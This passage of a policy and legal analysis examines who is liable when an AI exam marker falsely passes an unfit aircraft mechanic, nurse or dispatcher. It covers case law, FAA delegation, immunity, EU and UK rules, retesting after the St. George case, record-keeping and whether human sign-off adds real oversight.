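The passenger and the owner will probably start with the employer, which is normally liable for its staff's careless work and carries insurance. They can do this without proving anything about the exam. The employer may then try to recover the money from the exam body, arguing that it trusted the licence. In the US that argument is fairly weak. FAA rules bar a mechanic from approving a kind of work he has never done satisfactorily, unless he first shows that he can do it, for instance under the direct supervision of an experienced mechanic. Whoever assigned him the inspection therefore had a chance to notice how long he took.

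Someone suing the exam body has more to prove, including that a correct fail would have prevented the accident, because he could have resat the exam and passed with the same fault. Suppose a fail would have sent him for training that cures the fault in six cases out of ten, and the resit wrongly passes one in ten of those who still have it. The chance that the fault would have stayed out of the workplace is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 96%, which is much more likely than not. The exam body could reply that he picked up the bad habit later, but the recording shows him waiting two minutes during the exam. Recordings can therefore be used against the body that keeps them, which is a good reason for regulators to forbid deleting them early.

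One false pass doesn't prove carelessness, because even a well-tested assessor will sometimes pass someone who is unfit. A certifying body could show that it took care if it had tested its AI on hundreds of unfit performances, including staged timing errors. This would be harder if it had tested only for missing steps, particularly after Dion and colleagues found that an AI detected a late defibrillator shock in only two of six runs.

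The claimants also have to show that the exam body owed them a duty of care. English courts have been readier to find one when people are injured than when property is damaged. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a light aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger who was later hurt. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the House of Lords refused to find one where a surveyor had let a damaged ship sail and the cargo's owners lost their goods. Both cases concerned the certification of a machine. Certifying a person who may later mishandle a machine is a step further from the harm, so the passenger's claim is difficult, and the aircraft owner's is more difficult because it is for property damage.

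The exam body's claim against the vendor depends mostly on their contract. Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability, for example at one year's fees. On a contract the size of Long Beach's for reviewing emergency calls, the cap would be $68,000, and the exam body would bear any loss above that. A claim against the model developer would be harder still. The developer would point out that no model could have measured the soak if the vendor's software sent it one still picture every thirty seconds with no times attached.

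### Could software hold an examiner's authority?

Licensing authorities have let outsiders run tests for decades. In the US, 49 USC 44702 lets the head of the FAA delegate testing, and even the issuing of certificates, to "a qualified private person" or an employee whom that person supervises. The FAA uses this power to appoint designated mechanic examiners, who test candidates and, if the local FAA inspector allows it, issue temporary certificates. The agency can withdraw an examiner's authority at any time for any reason it considers appropriate, and anyone affected by an examiner's action can ask the agency to reconsider it.

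When the FAA delegates exams, it remains responsible for supervising the examiners. An older examiners' handbook, FAA (2006), states that the order does not relieve FAA staff of responsibility for instructing and guiding designated examiners. That supervision can be slow. AIN's *FAA orders retesting for 1,400 mechanics* (2009) reports that Bryan Tobias, who ran a testing business in San Antonio, averaged 150 to 250 exams a year over eight years. The agency eventually became suspicious of his unusually high success rate and volume, closed the operation and ordered 1,400 mechanics to retest. AIN's *FAA To Retest 1,400 Mechanics* (2009) reports that Tobias denied any wrongdoing. Each year of delay added about 200 people to the recall, and an AI that marks 1,000 candidates a month would add that many in six days.

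Software is neither a private person nor an employee, so on an ordinary reading it could not hold the FAA's delegation. A company can count as a person in US law, and one that used an AI to mark exams might ask for the authority in its own name. But the FAA's testing standards require an examiner to watch every project personally, so the agency would have to rewrite them before an AI could decide a mechanic's practical test, even with a human name on the certificate. A nursing board, or a state that certifies dispatchers, has to check its own statute for equivalent wording before it signs a contract.

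Two features of the FAA's scheme are worth copying into any contract for an AI assessor. The licensing body should be able to withdraw the AI's role immediately, without proving fault, and candidates should be able to have the body itself reconsider their results.

### Immunity

Even if the licensing authority was careless, the passenger may be unable to sue it. The US government accepts liability for many of its employees' mistakes under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but not for "discretionary functions", meaning choices that involve policy judgement. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), people sued over a fire in the lavatory of a Boeing 707, arguing that officials had certified the aircraft without properly inspecting it. The Supreme Court rejected the claims because deciding how many spot checks to make, and where, was a policy choice about limited resources.

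The protection doesn't apply when a binding rule leaves officials no choice. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from a licensed vaccine. The court let the case go ahead on the allegation that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the law required. By analogy, a federal authority's decision to use an AI, or to check 40 confident passes a month rather than 80, would probably be protected from suit. If its regulations required a monthly check and staff skipped it, the authority might be liable.

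This gives authorities an incentive to write their checks as optional guidance, since they then keep more of their immunity. Legislators should therefore make the important checks compulsory.

States have their own rules. California, for example, protects public bodies from liability for injuries caused by issuing a licence when the decision was discretionary. Private examiners and vendors can't assume that these protections cover them. The federal act covers government employees but not contractors, and courts look at how closely the agency controlled the work to tell the two apart.

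Many US states also shield emergency dispatchers or their centres from lawsuits over calls they handled in good faith, usually with an exception for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. The IAED column on AI call review raises, but does not answer, the question of whether such immunity would cover an AI that got a real call wrong or only a human operator who acted in good faith.

Nobody can sue the software itself, and whether the people and companies behind it are protected will probably depend on the wording of each statute. A law that protects "any person who in good faith" gives instructions to a caller suits a dispatcher but is a poor fit for an AI, because a program can't act in good or bad faith. A law that protects the dispatch centre for its emergency service may cover the centre's use of an AI but not the vendor. These laws were written for emergencies, and marking a simulated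 call isn't answering one, so an exam body that certifies an unfit dispatcher shouldn't count on having dispatchers' immunity.

### The rules in December 2026

Most rules about AI in assessment protect candidates, so they address false fails more than false passes. Several also do not cover licence exams.

#### England's exams regulator

Ofqual (2024) set out its policy on AI in April 2024 and updated it on 16 July 2026. Using AI as the sole marker still breaks its rules. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* relays the notice of the update, which says that the regulatory approach "remains the same". Williamson attributes the ban to the requirement for human judgement in marking and to the risks of bias, inaccuracy and poor transparency. Ofqual's 2024 policy did not count marking by fixed rules set by human experts as AI, so its ban did not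 cover a program that compares a wrench reading with a tolerance.

These rules cover the qualifications that Ofqual regulates in England, which would include a regulated college diploma in aircraft maintenance. But the Civil Aviation Authority issues the mechanic's licence, and the Nursing and Midwifery Council registers nurses. Ofqual's ban doesn't bind either regulator.

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts heavier duties, such as human oversight, record-keeping and risk management, on "high-risk" uses. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for education and employment, but an amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July moved the date to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was delays to the technical standards. Systems already in service by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public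 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private exam body that launched an AI assessor in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, though replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change.

It should be clearer whether a licence exam is high-risk. The education category covers AI that evaluates learning outcomes in "educational and vocational training institutions". Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), this includes systems that propose grades for exams counting towards a final result. In the EU, approved training organisations run many of the exams for mechanics, and those look covered. An exam that an aviation authority runs itself fits the wording less well.

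The employment category includes testing people during recruitment. A licence exam isn't recruitment, because passing it doesn't get anyone a particular job. But under the draft, "access to self-employment" also includes independent professionals whose access to work depends on an AI, and a lawyer could argue that this covers licence exams. A dispatch centre that used the same AI to choose trainees, or to score its staff's calls as Long Beach does, would be much more clearly within the category.

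Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, though systems in that class must have human oversight. Giving the AI a smaller role can help keep it out of the class. The draft guidelines exempt a tool that looks for odd patterns in examiners' past marks and leaves a person to investigate, which is close to the weakest of the four roles described at the start. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. Until the rules are clearer, an exam body in the EU should plan as if its assessor were high-risk, since nearly everything the Act would require is worth doing anyway.

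The July regulation also changed aviation law, but only for AI that is a safety component, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes. A program that assesses mechanics probably isn't a safety component.

#### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. Refusing someone a licence surely has such an effect. The right has exceptions for explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

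An exam body may be answerable for a false pass even if it only supplies a score and the authority decides. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a score that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had produced for a woman whose bank then refused her a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If an aviation authority follows an AI's verdict almost every time, the exam body may therefore be the one making the decision in law. The same reasoning suggests that this would still be true if someone signed off on the verdict without looking at the recording.

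The UK has since loosened its version of the article. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions, with safeguards, and treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Neither version helps the passenger with the broken wrist, because the rights belong to the mechanic, who had no reason to object to passing.

#### Product liability in the EU

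The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is more useful to the passenger. It treats software, including cloud software, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into law. An AI assessor already on sale stays under the 1985 directive, where the status of software is uncertain.

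Only individuals can claim, and only for injury and some kinds of property damage. Damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes is excluded. The passenger could claim for the wrist injury, but an airline couldn't claim for the aircraft. The passenger would still have to show that the assessor was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Where the technology makes this excessively difficult, a court may presume either the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows it is likely. A court can also order the maker to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the maker refuses. The maker of a component, such as the AI model, can also be liable if the fault is in that component.

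It is an open question whether a wrong exam mark makes software "defective" in this sense. The vendor would say that the software injured nobody, and that the accident happened fourteen months after the mark, following the actions of a mechanic and an employer.

#### US state law

In the US, the newest state rules mostly concern employers and discrimination. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and required them to tell people that they use it. California's regulations on automated employment decisions took effect on 1 October 2025 and require employers to keep the related records for four years. Colorado passed a broader law on consequential decisions in 2024, then delayed it until 30 June 2026 while legislators argued about rewriting it. A certifying body there needs to check which version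 applies.

Laws written for employers mostly don't cover state licence exams, but one older California rule does. It forbids the state's licensing boards to use an exam that has an adverse impact on a protected group, unless the exam is job-related. That would matter if an AI marked down nurses for their accents, but again it wouldn't help someone hurt by a nurse who shouldn't have passed.

### What to do once a false pass comes to light

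The accident investigators trace the missed crack to the two-minute soak, and the exam body finds the same mistake in the recording of his test. Every pass the AI gave on that task is now in doubt. The best-documented precedent is St. George Aviation, a Florida business that tested mechanics.

#### The St. George retests

Between October 1995 and the end of 1998, St. George issued fraudulent mechanic certificates. AVweb's *Special Counsel Wants 2,000 Mechanics Retested* reports that St. George's owner and an employee were convicted, and that some candidates had taken no test. Under 49 USC 44709, the FAA can re-examine any certificate holder. The agency couldn't tell which certificates were fraudulent, so it wrote to some 2,000 mechanics, according to Prentice's *Retesting Nightmare . . . Again* (2006).

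The FAA had earlier stopped the programme after 130 retests. It reasoned that 79% had passed, the business had been closed for two years, and there was "no conclusive measurable impact on aviation safety". Two officials in the agency's Orlando office objected and became whistle-blowers. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles such complaints, then pressed the FAA to retest another 1,228 mechanics.

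The officials had the better argument. If 79% passed, about 27 of the 130 failed, and the same rate among the other 1,228 would mean nearly 260 more mechanics who couldn't pass. This estimate is rough, because the first 130 may not have been typical and some competent mechanics would fail a written test years later. But the lack of measurable accidents was weak reassurance, because people seldom trace an accident back to an exam.

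Some mechanics sued before the FAA had acted against their certificates. A district court ordered the FAA to justify each re-examination and give each mechanic a hearing. In December 2005, an appeals court reversed this order because the mechanics should have used the FAA's appeal process first. It never decided whether retesting everyone was fair. In an earlier case at another school, a judge had sided with the mechanics. He was troubled that the FAA had chosen the examiner and then, when the examiner did his job badly, acted against the people he had tested. The full National Transportation Safety Board overruled him, holding that the burden of a retest did not outweigh the interest in keeping unqualified people from working on aircraft.

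The FAA's *Reexamination of Certain A&P Certificate Holders*, last updated in March 2026, confirms that more than 27 years after the last suspect certificate was issued, St. George's mechanics must still be re-examined unless they have since earned a higher inspection authorisation.

Prentice thinks employers should vouch for their mechanics instead of having them retested, since inspectors recheck most of a new mechanic's work and most of them had probably been tested properly. This would be quick, and an employer knows things that an exam can't show. But an employer who is short of mechanics has a reason to vouch for all of them, and may never have watched any of them wait for the dye. An employer's letter could help decide who retests first, but shouldn't replace the retest.

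#### Six steps for an AI's false passes

An exam body with good recordings can do better than the FAA could, because it can find out who was affected. For the landing-gear case, the steps would be:

1. **Preserve the evidence the same day.** Stop all automatic deletion, and require the vendor to keep the exact version of the AI that marked the test, along with its instructions and settings.
2. **Find out what the flaw is.** Stage the inspection with soaks of two, five and ten minutes. If the AI credits all three, it is ignoring time, and every other timed step is suspect too.
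3. **Find everyone it affected.** Suppose 900 people have passed on this task since the last test that would have caught the flaw. If an examiner needs three minutes to check each soak, that is 45 hours' work. It might find 70 people who wiped the dye off early and 20 whose recordings don't show it.
4. **Restrict duties by risk.** Any of those 90 who approve crack inspections alone should stop at once. Those who work under supervision can continue if a second mechanic repeats the inspection. Nobody needs to stop changing tyres.
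5. **Retest the missing skill.** Expert examiners should do this, free of charge and within days, using parts with known cracks.
6. **Notify employers and certificate holders.** Employers need to know which work to stop and which finished work to inspect again. The letter should state that the exam failed to test the skill properly, and shouldn't suggest that the mechanic cheated.

Rechecking aircraft is more urgent than retesting people, because an aircraft could already be flying with a cracked fitting. The employer has to find the parts each of the 90 people inspected and have someone else inspect them.

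The FAA's retests are a poor model for the fifth step. According to the FAA's *Designated Mechanic Examiner (DME) Brian Tobias*, mechanics Tobias had certified for both airframes and engines are asked 60 written questions and 15 oral ones. The mechanic in this case might correctly answer "ten minutes" and still wait only two. The FAA's limit on attempts is more useful. Someone who fails may either surrender the certificate or deposit it with the agency and try once more within 45 days. The second attempt gives an unfit person another chance to pass by luck, so a different examiner should conduct it.

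The third and fourth steps differ for nurses and dispatchers. A nurse whom the AI passed without a wristband check can keep working while a colleague confirms each patient's identity. A dispatch centre records its calls, so it can check a dispatcher's last fifty for leading questions before deciding whether to take her off the phones.

The re-examination power has to exist before anyone needs it. The FAA has it by statute. A private certifying body should write it into the agreement that candidates accept, along with a promise to pay for retests when the assessor was at fault. The body might also cover lost wages, because the candidates didn't choose the AI.

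### Records to keep for each decision

None of these steps works without records, and the same records would decide most of the lawsuits. For each candidate, the exam body should keep:

- the full recording from every camera and microphone, with tool logs, paperwork and photographs of the finished work
- the task, the wording of each requirement and the pass rule on that date
- the exact version of the AI, its instructions and its settings
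- its answer on each requirement, the evidence it relied on and the time at which that evidence appears
- its stated confidence, the calibrated probability, the thresholds in force and any trigger that applied
- each examiner's first and final mark, and what the examiner had seen before giving it
- who signed, which parts of the recording they opened and for how long
- what the body told the candidate, and any appeal, correction or retest

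The body should also keep the log of changes to the assessor and the results of every test that justified using the AI for that task. If it can't get the model's exact version from the developer, it should at least record the model's name, the date and the model's verdicts on the body's fixed set of test recordings.

It is sensible to keep these records for as long as the person holds the licence, plus the time allowed for lawsuits. The EU AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but in the St. George case that minimum would have expired before the landing gear collapsed. Privacy law favours shorter retention because the files contain faces and voices. A fair compromise is to keep the complete recording for several years and the parts that show critical steps for longer, with strict limits on who can open them.

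### Does a human signature help?

Many bodies, including the British awarding bodies City & Guilds and NCFE, insist that a named person must answer for every mark. NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback* requires assessors to review and critically evaluate what the AI produces. This makes sense because a named examiner can refuse to sign, can explain the decision to an inquiry and has a professional reputation to lose. Delegation laws like the FAA's also require a person to hold the authority.

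An examiner can easily sign a result without checking it. One who signs 120 results in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, although the practical exam may have lasted most of a morning. Signing without checking moves the blame from the organisation that chose the AI to an employee who had no real chance to catch its mistake. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. Even an examiner who does check may defer to the AI because of automation bias.

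The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that human oversight should be part of using AI well, not a reason to avoid it. It notes that human markers get tired and their standards drift, and describes a project in which the AI agreed with benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, sent doubtful answers to people and kept an audit trail. The association exists to promote technology in assessment, and there could still be many false passes at 91% agreement. But it is right that a good record of how the AI reached a mark may be more useful to an investigator than a signature. Williamson leaves open how much human involvement is enough for accountability.

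A signature should describe what the signer did. An examiner who watched the soak can sign for that judgement. If the AI passed the candidate without an examiner, the decision should carry the name of the official who approved the AI for that task, based on test results that anyone can later inspect. That official, unlike the examiner with four minutes, had the power to demand better tests. Where the law requires a human to judge each candidate, as Ofqual's rules do, the official's signature isn't enough and an examiner has to do the marking.

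The planted cases that the body uses to test its examiners will also show whether they check the results they sign. If an examiner signs 19 out of 20 planted false passes, the body should give examiners more time or stop claiming that a human checks each result.

In the landing-gear case, the mechanic answers for wiping the dye off early and the employer for letting him work unwatched. The examiner deserves some blame for signing a result he hadn't checked, but much less if the exam body gave him only four minutes to check it. The exam body bears most of the responsibility for the false pass because it chose the assessor, could have tested it with a staged two-minute soak before launch, and decided how much time its examiners had.
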